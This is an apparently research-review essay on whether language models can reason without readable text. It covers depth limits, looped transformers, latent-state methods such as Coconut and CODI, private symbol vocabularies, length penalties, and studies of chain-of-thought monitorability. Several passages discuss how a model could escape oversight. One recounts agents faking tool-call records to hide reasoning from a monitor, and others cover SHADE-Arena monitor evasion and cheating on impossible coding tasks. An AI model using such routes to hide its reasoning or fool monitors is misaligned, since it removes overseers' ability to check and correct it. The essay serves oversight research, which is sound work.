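The figure for looping assumes that the loops don't share their stored results. If the early loops for one token can read what the late loops stored for the previous token, a hidden calculation can continue from token to token. Sheffield and colleagues note that the depth then grows with the length of the text.

Sheffield and colleagues' measure also defines readable tokens broadly. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to use it by imitating human text, code or images, and if nobody has since redesigned the model to use it for some other kind of data. If reinforcement learning later turns the reasoning into private shorthand, the depth stays the same, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text. They chose this rule so that a company can work out the depth before it trains a model.

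### Why internalization leaves the number unchanged

Training changes a network's weights but not the order in which its operations depend on one another. The 64-layer model has 5,504 levels when its weights are random, and it still has 5,504 after it learns to multiply without writing down the steps. Sheffield and colleagues apply this point to stepwise internalization.

Internalization makes better use of a network's existing depth. In Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiment, a two-layer network trained with stepwise internalization succeeded where a directly trained 12-layer network failed, so the training method mattered far more than depth for that task.

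An overseer who knows that a new model is no deeper than the last one can conclude that the limit on silent reasoning between tokens hasn't risen. The new model may still do much more silent reasoning than its predecessor if the predecessor was well below that limit.

### Is the ceiling low enough?

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* relays an objection from Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who had asked experts in circuit complexity about arguments of this kind. They agreed that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The essay takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already perform more than a hundred serial operations per token.

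The company example shows why he may be right. A context of 131,072 tokens can't describe a chain of more than 131,072 people, and doubling covers a chain of that length in 17 rounds. Even if each round took three layers, a 64-layer network would have 13 to spare. The theorems about fixed depth don't rule out this sort of task for a real model, because its inputs are never long enough for them to apply. The depth limit matters more for problems with no known parallel shortcut, such as the general planning problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite. Nobody has shown that deceiving an overseer is as hard as that problem.

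Others have set the danger line much higher. The essay quotes a definition by Fabien Roger under which a model still relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 serial operations without putting the information into words. Roger counts about 400 such operations in a forward pass of GPT-3, so that model could loop 250 times per token and still qualify. (He counts a few operations per layer, far fewer than the 86 in the formula above, so the two scales can't be compared directly.)

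Where the line should be depends on how much silent reasoning a model needs to escape oversight. The essay's estimate of that amount fell after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents had faked records of tool calls, the requests by which a model runs other software. A model that can do this well needs only enough silent reasoning to set up the fake records. It can then use them to hide further reasoning from the monitor, so it doesn't have to work out a whole plan in one forward pass.

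According to the essay, twice GPT-4's depth would probably not be enough for a robust strategy of this kind, but 10 or 20 times might be. The essay also cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents pursue a hidden harmful task alongside their assigned one. Both are informed guesses that no experiment has tested.

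One reply to Irving is that the ceiling has risen slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open models that reason in text, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The essay quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

Sheffield and colleagues also project how fast depth will grow. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. If that number grows with the square root of training computation, depth grows with the eighth root of training computation. Training computation for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, so depth would grow about 22% a year (5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22) and double every three to four years.

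Two recent models don't fit this pattern. Most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's calculated depth comes from a small balancing procedure that repeats many times, adding about 200 levels in each of the model's 61 layers. The procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it can't contain any reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues treat the added depth as a flaw in their measure. Kimi K3 gets its extra depth from a kind of attention that keeps a running summary of the text in hidden states. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

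Slow growth in depth doesn't resolve Irving's objection, because the ceiling may already be too high. Even small increases in depth may also have large effects. The essay cites a study of the tasks models can complete without written reasoning, which measured a task's length by the time a person would need for it. In open models, that length doubled with 1.3 times as many layers. If depth grows 1.22 times a year, it would increase that much in about 16 months. The essay's author, who worked on the study, warns that it had several confounders. One may be that deeper models tend to be better in other ways too. Extra loops through the same layers also probably help less than extra layers do.

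### Testing models before they can write

Researchers can avoid the argument over ceilings by measuring what models do without writing. But a model may include some working in its answer, as Qwen3's direct mode does. Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, prevented this by telling models, for example, to reply to an unrelated task in Italian if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if 2 + 5 is greater. The language of the first word reveals the model's decision, so the model has to do the comparison before it writes anything.

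The benchmark has 250 items in each of eight areas, including arithmetic, logic, cause and effect, and what people believe. Each item appears twice, once with its two conditions in each order, for a total of 4,000. The correct reply is never in English, so the model must also overcome its tendency to answer in the language of the question. Hagendorff and Fabi tested 18 models without reasoning modes, the most recent from spring 2025.

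| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 75% |
| Grok-2 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the lowest scores must partly reflect a tendency to answer in English. In a control test where English was always correct, the models averaged 86.5%. Hagendorff and Fabi take this as a sign that the models were reasoning and not just reacting to the wording, but a model that always answered in English would have scored 100%.

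A model that ignored the conditions and picked a language by habit would get scores on the two tests that add up to about 100%, because it would lose on one test whatever it gained on the other. If GPT-4.5 did about as well as the average model on the control, its scores add up to more than 160%, so it must have worked out many of the answers silently.

The steps were few and easy, though, and some items tested common knowledge, such as whether sound travels faster in solids than in gases. In a harder arithmetic test with increasingly large numbers, GPT-4.5 averaged 95% and Qwen2.5-72B's score fell by 66 percentage points. But GPT-4o mini averaged 86%, far above its 40% on the main benchmark, and Hagendorff and Fabi suspect it used a shortcut. The sum in the question was always wrong by about 20%, so a model could have detected the error with a rough estimate.

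The result most relevant to deception comes from questions that asked models to predict what someone believes, such as what a person will think is in a jar labelled "cookies" that really contains buttons. GPT-4.5 got 95% of these questions right, and the next best model got 65%. Predicting a false belief is one of the skills a deceiver needs, and GPT-4.5 could do this without writing anything first.

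Studies of multi-step recall test silent reasoning with facts the model already knows. Anthropic's question about Dallas, for example, takes two steps, or hops, because the model must first recall Texas and then Austin. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier research found that models often fail such questions even when they answer each half correctly on its own. In some of these failures, the model retrieves the linking fact correctly, but its higher layers don't use it.

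The one-way flow of information through the layers could explain this. If a network stores state capitals in its middle layers but identifies Texas only in a later one, it can't look up the capital in the same pass unless an even later layer also stores that fact. If the model writes "Texas", it can look up the capital in the next pass.

That explanation assumes that the network handles the hops in order, each in higher layers than the last. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption, using questions with two, three and four hops. In the experiments on internalized arithmetic, one network did the steps in layer order and another did them in parallel. If recall can also work in parallel, the number of layers may limit it less than that explanation suggests.

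Redwood Research, which wants companies to disclose the depth of their models, also suggests measuring what the models can do without written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to do this, which makes the results of all such tests uncertain. A test can underestimate a model that is only told to answer directly, because the model may not make full use of its forward pass. Heavy fine-tuning can teach the model new skills, so the test can overestimate what the original model could do. This effect can be large. Training brought the direct answers of Duan and colleagues' decision model almost up to the average accuracy of its written reasoning, without adding any layers.

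## Can a model reason in hidden states instead of words?

Small models can reason in hidden states, at least on short problems. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested several versions of GPT-2 on grade-school word problems. A version that took six hidden steps got 42% right, the same as a version that wrote out its working, but needed about 12 forward passes per problem instead of 31. Results on harder problems are less clear. Passing hidden states from token to token also makes a large model slow to train.

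Hidden steps are appealing because a token holds very little information. The models in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Xi Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) have a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens and a hidden state of 1,536 numbers. Picking one token conveys at most log₂ 100,352 ≈ 16.6 bits. At two bytes a number, the hidden state takes up 1,536 × 16 = 24,576 bits, nearly 1,500 times as many, though much of that may be redundant. The key-value cache preserves some of the information the token leaves out, but only for use in higher layers, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token.

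### Passing on the last hidden state

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a method that lets a model reason without reducing its hidden state to a single token at each step. A special marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. Each forward pass then runs as usual, but instead of picking a token, the model takes its last hidden state as the next input, in place of the numbers that would normally represent a token. After a fixed number of these steps, a second marker switches the model back to text.

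The training follows the staged schedule of stepwise internalization, but replaces the deleted text with hidden steps. For 37 × 24, two hidden steps first replace 37 × 20 = 740, then four replace both partial products, and so on until no text is left before the answer. Training scores the model only on the remaining text, so the hidden steps only have to help the model predict that text and don't have to encode the words they replace.

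CODI, a method from 2025, gives the hidden steps a more direct training target. Its student reasons in hidden states and learns both to give the right answer and to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in text, according to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that the teacher and student train side by side and that the matching happens at one key token. The 2023 distillation method also copied a teacher's hidden states, but its student had to do all its reasoning in a single pass, while CODI's student gets an extra pass for each hidden step.

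Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained or obtained GPT-2 Small versions of both methods and tested them on GSM8K and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. In each puzzle, the model gets a list of rules about invented categories ("every yumpus is a rempus") and has to work out which category someone belongs to. ProsQA has more chains of rules that don't lead to the answer.

| Method | GSM8K | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
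|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42%, 31 tokens | 99%, 93 tokens | 74%, 52 tokens |
| No reasoning | 17%, 3 tokens | 88%, 3 tokens | 76%, 10 tokens |
| Coconut | 33%, 9 tokens | 99%, 9 tokens | 98%, 16 tokens |
| CODI | 42%, 12 tokens | 95%, 12 tokens | 82%, 18 tokens |

The token counts include hidden steps, since each takes a full forward pass and so uses about as much compute as a token. On GSM8K, CODI therefore saved about 60% of the passes without losing accuracy, and Coconut saved 70% but got fewer problems right. The written working here consisted of bare equations, so these savings come on top of those from terse writing. Both methods have run on models with up to 4 billion weights, but a six-step budget is far smaller than the thousands of tokens that a modern reasoning model writes.

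Hao and colleagues think hidden states have a particular advantage in planning, because one state can hold several options at once. In one ProsQA puzzle about someone called Alex, they made the model return to text after one hidden step to see which category it would name next. The model gave some probability to several categories, with "lempus" highest at 0.33. After two hidden steps, it gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through a first category other than "lempus". A model reasoning in words would have had to choose one category at the first step. Keeping several options open resembles breadth-first search, in which a program explores all the branches at one level before going deeper.

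Most of Coconut's improvement on these puzzles came from its training schedule, according to Hao and colleagues' control experiments. A model that went through the same training stages with no hidden steps got 95.5% on ProsQA, against Coconut's 97.0%. Replacing the hidden steps with a meaningless pause token gave 96.6%. These results weaken the explanation that Coconut solves the puzzles by comparing several courses of action in its hidden steps. That would be worrying for oversight, since planning a deception also involves such comparisons.

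On word problems, however, the hidden steps clearly helped. In Hao and colleagues' own tests, Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8K, compared with 21.6% for the version without hidden steps and 24.1% for the version with pause tokens. Ordinary stepwise internalization, with its finer schedule, had still reached 30% without hidden steps. Coconut also needed written steps to learn to reason in hidden states. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained it on questions and answers alone, it scored 14.4%, slightly below a model with no reasoning.

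Soft tokens are a compromise between words and hidden states. Suppose a model is about to write a digit and gives "7" a probability of 0.7 and "8" a probability of 0.3. An ordinary model picks one of them. With soft tokens, the next input is 0.7 times the numbers that represent "7" plus 0.3 times those that represent "8". This preserves the model's uncertainty, and an overseer can still see which words went into the mixture, at least when a few words make up most of it.

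### How many hidden steps does the model use?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested how much the hidden steps contribute by inserting the end marker after zero, one, two or more steps and comparing each answer with the one the model gave after all six. On the logic puzzles, the models often gave the same answer however many steps they took, which fits Hao and colleagues' control experiments.

The model's answer changed more often on word problems. In one, a man fetches five pails of water every morning and six every afternoon, and each pail holds five litres. The model answered 85 with no hidden steps or one, 55 (the correct answer) after two, 165 after three, and 55 again after four. The last two steps didn't change the answer.

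Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that either the tasks are too easy to need hidden steps or the benefit comes from the training rather than the extra computation. Their result shows that a count of hidden steps can overstate how much hidden reasoning a model did, but it doesn't rule out that a model could use more steps on a harder task.

They then tried to read the steps the models did use. The conversion that normally turns the last hidden state into token probabilities also works on a hidden step, though the model never writes the result. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. The full working is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, and those intermediate numbers appeared among the most probable tokens at the hidden steps.

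When Dilgren and Wiegreffe could take the starting numbers from the question, they recovered a complete correct solution for 71% to 93% of the problems the models got right, and for 24% to 36% of those the models got wrong. So the models seem to follow much the same steps as a person would on the problems they get right.

This is encouraging but of limited use to an overseer so far. The search looked for solutions the researchers already had, while an overseer looking for a deceptive plan wouldn't know what the plan was. Arithmetic also suits the method because most of a solution consists of numbers that are single tokens. Both kinds of model had also learned their hidden steps from human-style working. Without that training, the steps might become unreadable, as the 2023 emulator's hidden states did.

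### Symbols without a human meaning

A model can also keep writing tokens but stop using words. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, gave models 64 new symbols with names such as A, F and BB. The model writes up to 128 of them in place of its chain of thought and then gives its reply in ordinary language. The symbols start with random numbers attached to them, so training has to give them a use. It does this in three steps:

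1. The model processes a question, a written chain of thought, a string of symbols and the answer. The symbols can draw on the written reasoning, but the software prevents the answer from doing so. Anything useful in the written reasoning can reach the answer only through the hidden states at the symbols' positions.
2. The model sees the question alone and produces its own string of symbols. Training then raises the probability of that string followed by the correct answer. The researchers go through the first two steps three times.
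3. Reinforcement learning rewards strings of symbols that lead to good replies, with another language model as the judge.

Ramji and colleagues tested the method on models with 3, 4 and 8 billion weights. These are their main results for the largest, Qwen3-8B. The token counts include the visible reply.

| Version | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, reasoning mode off | 82.4%, 1,205 tokens | 44.9%, 767 tokens | 23.3%, 3,981 tokens |
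| Trained to reason in words | 92.6%, 1,671 tokens | 51.5%, 1,382 tokens | 25.6%, 9,343 tokens |
| Trained to reason in symbols | 90.8%, 144 tokens | 50.5%, 174 tokens | 24.4%, 3,438 tokens |
| Stepwise internalization | 88.6%, 169 tokens | not tested | not tested |

On MATH-500, the symbols cut the number of tokens by a factor of 11.6 and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Earlier attempts to remove written reasoning did far worse on competition mathematics. The AIME result is less impressive. At most 128 of the 3,438 tokens can be symbols, so the model still wrote more than 3,300 tokens of ordinary text. It probably did most of its reasoning in words on the hardest problems.

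Stepwise internalization, which used no symbols, also did surprisingly well, finishing about two points behind on MATH-500. Its replies averaged 169 tokens, enough for a short written solution, so the model may still have written out some of its reasoning. But the result suggests that the symbols account for only a small part of the saving.

Ramji and colleagues tested whether the symbols carry information by shuffling them, which lowered the MATH-500 score from 90.6% to 82.8%. Keeping only the first 32 symbols lowered it to 84.6%, so both the order and number of the symbols matter. Fine-tuning the model on questions and answers with no reasoning had produced 85.8%, so the symbols seem to add about five points on this test.

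After training, the model used a few symbols very often and most of them rarely, much as people use words. Ramji and colleagues suggest that monitors could study strings of these symbols, but they did not establish what any symbol means. Under Sheffield and colleagues' definition, the symbols don't count as readable text because the model didn't learn them by imitating people. A chain of 128 symbols therefore lengthens the longest possible hidden calculation by 128 passes.

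### Why feedback between tokens slows training

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text and can process all the tokens in parallel, as it does when it reads a question. Suppose a network with 24 layers trains on a passage of 8,192 tokens. The first layer processes all the positions at once, then the second layer does the same, and after 24 stages the network has made a prediction at every position. This works because each layer depends only on what lower layers have computed.

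If the last hidden state at each position feeds into the next position, the network can't start on the second token until the first has gone through all 24 layers. The passage then takes 24 × 8,192 = 196,608 consecutive stages. The total arithmetic barely changes, but the chip can do far less of it at once, which leaves much of its capacity unused. Coconut has this problem on a small scale. With six hidden steps, each training example takes seven forward passes in a row, and 2,000 hidden steps would take 2,001.

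Ramji and colleagues' symbols largely avoid the problem because once the model has generated a string of them, training can process the whole string at once, as it does with words.

Wang and colleagues found a shortcut for hidden states. Their full-bandwidth transformer still writes an ordinary token at every step, but it combines the token with the last hidden state:

next input = (W₁ h) ⊙ σ(W₂ e)

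Here h is the last hidden state, e is the list of numbers that represents the token just written, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through.

To train the model, Wang and colleagues run it over the whole passage several times. The first pass uses only tokens, as usual. In the second, each position also receives the hidden state that the first pass produced at the previous position. A third pass uses the states from the second. All positions in a pass can still run at once, because every state they need already exists. Three passes through 24 layers take 72 stages, instead of 196,608.

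Extra passes require more computation, so Wang and colleagues used ordinary single-pass training for the first 75% of the run. In one schedule, 22% of the training then used two passes and 3% used three, which took 0.75 + 2 × 0.22 + 3 × 0.03 = 1.28 times the usual computation. Without the three-pass training, the model's predictions broke down when the feedback continued for longer than it had in training.

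The models had 1 billion weights. The table gives their scores after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. HumanEval is a programming test, and the models had three attempts at each problem.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 400 billion training tokens | 68.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion | 71.0% | 45.4% | 47.2% |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, with a second pass over the prompt | 71.8% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
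| Standard, 1 trillion | 70.1% | 47.4% | 50.0% |

These gains are useful and require less than 1% more arithmetic per written token. The evidence that hidden states can replace written reasoning is weaker. Before instruction tuning, the feedback often shortened the written reasoning, but much of this effect disappeared afterwards. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to copy the style of its training examples, in which ordinary models had written out their reasoning in full.

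Another of their tests suggests that the model doesn't do much long hidden reasoning. They took four finished answers, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to rebuild the model's internal states from the text alone with a few parallel passes. After three passes, the rebuilt states predicted the same next token as the original states at 99.88% of positions. Each pass moves information forward by only one position, so three passes should not have been able to reproduce a hidden calculation carried across hundreds of tokens. Wang and colleagues' shortcut may therefore need little compute partly because it teaches the model to use only short hidden chains. The design would still permit longer ones, and they acknowledge that it makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder.

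### What more reinforcement learning would change

In reinforcement learning, a model has to write each practice attempt one token at a time before anyone can score it. A recurrent model computes its hidden states as it writes, which adds almost no computation. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* therefore argues that recurrent designs become more practical as developers shift computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

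Suppose that feedback makes the parallel parts of training ten times slower and has no effect on the speed of generating attempts. If generation takes up 10% of the original training time, the whole run takes 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 times as long. If generation takes up 80%, the run takes 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times as long. That is still a large slowdown, but a developer might accept it for a large enough improvement.

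After generating attempts, reinforcement learning software must calculate how to adjust the weights. For an ordinary transformer, it does this for all the tokens of an attempt at once. When a model feeds its hidden states back in as input, each state affects all the later ones, so an exact calculation has to trace those effects back through the whole attempt, step by step.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways around this but haven't tested either in reinforcement learning. The first is to save the hidden states from the original attempt and treat them as fixed numbers. This restores parallel processing, but training then can't directly teach the model to store something at one step because it will be useful fifty steps later. The second is to use several parallel passes again, but then the training signal would reach back only a few tokens. Both make it harder for the model to learn the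 long hidden chains that would matter most for opaque scheming.

Private symbols have none of these difficulties, and Ramji and colleagues trained theirs with a standard reinforcement learning method. A developer determined to avoid the cost of reasoning in words would probably find symbols easier to adopt than hidden states.

### What looping saves

Looped transformers, the design that OpenAI reportedly used in GPT-6 Astra, avoid the training problem in a different way. All positions go through the layers together on the first pass and again on the second, so training stays parallel. Loops let the model do more computation before each token, but they don't replace written reasoning.

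| Model | Weights | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 32 |
| Ouro (2025) | 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2 (2026) | 3 billion | 2 |
| Loopie (2026) | 20 billion, about 2 billion active per token | 2 |

Raschka illustrates the limited savings from looping with Nanbeige4.2, which runs each token through its 22 layers twice. The model stores about half as many layer weights as an ordinary 44-layer model but does about the same amount of arithmetic. Its key-value cache is no smaller either, because the second pass produces different hidden states and the model needs separate cache entries for each pass. Its developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, but the model got worse.

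Looping four times therefore cuts the number of stored layers by 75% compared with an ordinary model of the same depth. This reduction doesn't apply to computing, since four loops take four times as much arithmetic as running the same layers once.

For a long time this made looping a poor bargain. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, note that a developer with N times as much computation usually did better by adding N times as many weights than by looping N times. By that standard, Huginn's competitor is a model with 32 × 3.5 = 112 billion weights. Gao and colleagues designed Loopie to beat an ordinary model that takes the same time to train. Their starting point was this approximation:

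arithmetic ∝ L × D² × R

L is the number of stored layers, D is the hidden size and R is the number of loops. The ordinary model had 48 layers and a hidden size of 2,048. Storing 24 layers and running each one twice leaves the arithmetic unchanged but halves the largest part of the memory that training needs for intermediate results. With that memory free, each chip could process twice as many passages at a time, which it does more efficiently. Gao and colleagues spent the time they gained on a bigger network, with 27 layers and a hidden size of 2,304. Its arithmetic relative to the ordinary model is

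(27 × 2,304² × 2) ÷ (48 × 2,048²) ≈ 1.42

Loopie does about 42% more arithmetic per token than the ordinary model but takes about the same time to train. It trailed the ordinary model at first, overtook it on the average of eight tests after roughly 600 billion training tokens, and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. Gao and colleagues call the improvement substantial. It helps a developer who pays for chips by the hour, and Loopie also stores a third fewer weights. But the improvement came from using the hardware better, and some of it may be due to the extra arithmetic alone.

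The essay on Astra cites a study in which running the same layers twice made a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many weights. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion weights would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion and need about a quarter less memory for its weights. But if the whole network ran twice, it would do as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 14.5 trillion weights, 45% more than the 10-trillion-weight model.

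Looping could reduce computation if only the difficult tokens went through extra rounds. Raschka describes a 2025 design, Mixture-of-Recursions, in which a small learned component sets the number of rounds for each token. The smallest version did worse than an ordinary transformer. Larger versions caught up and often did better, but at the largest training budget several of the designs performed almost equally well. Ouro can also select an early exit, but its released software runs all four rounds first.

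Alternatively, extra loops could let a model write less. A model that runs every layer twice saves arithmetic only if it writes fewer than half as many tokens. Loopie's developers gave it two trillion tokens of further training, which included reasoning examples, and then used reinforcement learning to improve its written reasoning rather than train it to stop writing.

Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops because each further loop added less than the same computation could have added elsewhere, and Nanbeige's developers reached a similar conclusion. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) tests a method for using more loops, on mixture-of-experts models with up to about 1.7 billion weights. If such methods work on large models, developers could raise the limit on hidden reasoning quickly, because the number of loops is easier to change than the number of layers. Huginn rarely ran 64 loops in training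 but can use 64 effectively afterwards.

Those extra loops may also be harder to read than Coconut's hidden steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a 2025 study in which Lu and colleagues converted Huginn's hidden states into words and found that the words became less meaningful as depth increased.

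## Does pressure for shorter reasoning hide it?

A developer can also keep the reasoning in ordinary words and train the model to use fewer of them. Some methods remove more than 70% of the reasoning tokens with little loss of accuracy. In experiments on small models in 2026, a monitor could usually still identify what had influenced an answer from the shortened text, but it missed many more influences when the pressure to shorten was strongest.

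### Rewarding brevity

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and a length penalty lowers the reward for the longer ones. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give the formula that the Chinese developer of Kimi k1.5 published in 2025:

reward = c + β × ℓ

λ = 0.5 − (n − n_min) ÷ (n_max − n_min)

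Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the length of the attempt, and n_min and n_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts at the same problem. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For a correct answer, ℓ equals λ. For a wrong answer, ℓ is the lower of λ and zero, so the model gets no bonus for a short wrong answer.

Suppose β is 0.2, the shortest attempt has 500 tokens and the longest has 2,500.

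| Attempt | λ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | 0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, 2,500 tokens | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, 2,500 tokens | −0.5 | −0.1 |

This penalty depends on each attempt's length relative to the others, so the pressure to shorten continues however short the attempts get. Once they range from 200 to 400 tokens, a correct 400-token answer gets a reward of 0.9, just as the 2,500-token one did before.

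*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trains a model with a target length in the prompt, such as "Think for 1000 tokens", and subtracts 0.0003 from the reward for every token above or below it. With that target, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores 1 and a correct answer of 3,000 scores 0.4. Targets in training ranged from 100 to 4,000 tokens. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens with a target of 100 scores −0.17, less than the 0 given to a wrong answer of the right length. The formula also penalises answers that are too short, so a model can learn to pad. A second version sets only an upper limit. After training, the user can choose the number, which gives finer control than the low, medium and high effort settings on commercial models.

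ThinkPrune, another method that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested, uses a cruder, fixed budget. It cuts off every attempt at a set number of tokens and marks it wrong if it hasn't reached the answer, so attempts that already fit face no further pressure to get shorter. Developers can also sample several solutions and train on the shortest correct one. *APR* (2026) describes ShorterBetter, which uses the shortest correct attempt as the target in reinforcement learning.

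Pressure to shorten reasoning is common. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) lists Kimi, Magistral and MiniMax-M1 among the models trained with length penalties, and GLM-4.1V and Qwen3 among those whose developers interrupt long reasoning. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes combining a length penalty with selected reasoning examples to make a 3-billion-weight model efficient enough for small devices.

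### Tokens saved and accuracy lost

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open reasoning models on competition mathematics with each method. The table gives their accuracy on MATH-500 and the average length of their reasoning in tokens.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92%, 4,406 | 89%, 5,497 | 92%, 5,050 |
| Fixed budget (ThinkPrune) | 91%, 1,781 | 93%, 1,061 | 93%, 3,410 |
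| Kimi's relative penalty | 91%, 855 | 90%, 893 | 90%, 1,467 |
| L1, target of 3,000 | 87%, 2,687 | 87%, 2,474 | 67%, 1,422 |
| L1, target of 512 | 68%, 347 | 69%, 436 | 68%, 1,231 |

Kimi's penalty removed 81% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning and lowered its score by one percentage point. L1 with a target of 3,000 tokens left three times as much text but lowered the score more. How the pressure is applied therefore matters at least as much as how many tokens it removes. Aggarwal and Welleck got better results with L1 on their own 1.5-billion-weight model, which scored about 1% below a version trained without length targets.

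A larger model lost more accuracy. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty that applied only when every attempt at a problem was correct. Its median reasoning on one set of science questions fell from 681 tokens to 230. Accuracy dropped from 50% to 44% on GPQA Diamond and from 78% to 59% on AIME problems. The training used only science questions, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of brevity and applied it to mathematics that needed more working. It was also terse before the training, as on the apple-tree problem, so it probably had less padding to lose.

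Researchers disagree about whether these losses are avoidable. A reward applies to a whole attempt, so penalising a long correct answer discourages necessary steps as well as redundant ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem and a method that tries to solve it by scoring necessary and redundant tokens separately. Another method penalises length more on easy questions than on hard ones. But *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes the losses to poor reinforcement learning technique. Its training recipe uses a simple length cut-off and shortens outputs by over 70%, with better accuracy than earlier methods.

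### Padding, shorthand and silent steps

Suppose a model used to work out 37 × 24 by writing "Okay, let me work this out. 37 × 20 = 740. 37 × 4 = 148. Let me check that. 740 + 148 = 888." If, after training for shorter reasoning, it writes only the three equations, the training has cut padding. If it writes "740 148 sum 888", or something odder, the steps are still in the text but in shorthand. If it writes "740, so 888", the step that produced 148 now happens inside the network.

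Researchers could tell these apart by deleting 37 × 4 = 148 and everything after it from the long version, then making both the old model and the new one answer immediately. If both usually succeed on problems like this, the old model never needed to write that step. If only the new one succeeds, training has taught it to do the step without writing it. If both fail, the new model still needs to write the step in some form.

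To test whether the new model uses shorthand, researchers replace its text with a plain paraphrase and let it continue. If its accuracy holds, its words probably mean what they appear to mean. A drop in accuracy means the original wording carried something that the paraphrase lost.

These tests need the old model for comparison, because reasoning can be defective without any pressure to shorten it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) finds that correct answers to grade-school mathematics often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems, even when training puts no pressure on how the reasoning looks. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) frames the question as whether the information behind an answer passes through the written reasoning or goes directly from the prompt to the answer.

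*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses controlled changes of this kind to measure hidden dependence and redundant text separately. Training for efficiency substantially reduced both redundancy and token use, while training for faithfulness had a fairly modest effect on measured faithfulness. If that holds generally, training a model to write less is easier than training it to write more faithfully.

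Accuracy and token counts can't replace such tests. When Aggarwal and Welleck asked their trained models for short reasoning, the models scored up to 10% higher than the originals did at the same length. The trained models may have learned which steps are worth writing, or they may do more of the reasoning in each forward pass.

Even cutting padding can harm oversight. A length penalty discourages remarks like "the user seems to want a yes, so I'll say yes", which don't help a model calculate an answer but are what monitors look for.

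### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) is the most thorough study of how the length of reasoning affects monitoring. It uses 13 evaluations with a total of 24 environments. In each, one model does a task and a second model, usually GPT-5 Thinking, reads the output and tries to detect a particular fact about the first model's behaviour.

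Some evaluations change the prompt, for example by adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical question. If the answer changes, the monitor has to find signs of that influence in the reasoning. Others use mathematics and physics problems that, as far as experts can tell, require one of a few known theorems, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. A third kind uses tasks where the outcome reveals the behaviour. For example, a model that passes the tests on an impossible coding task must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect the cheating.

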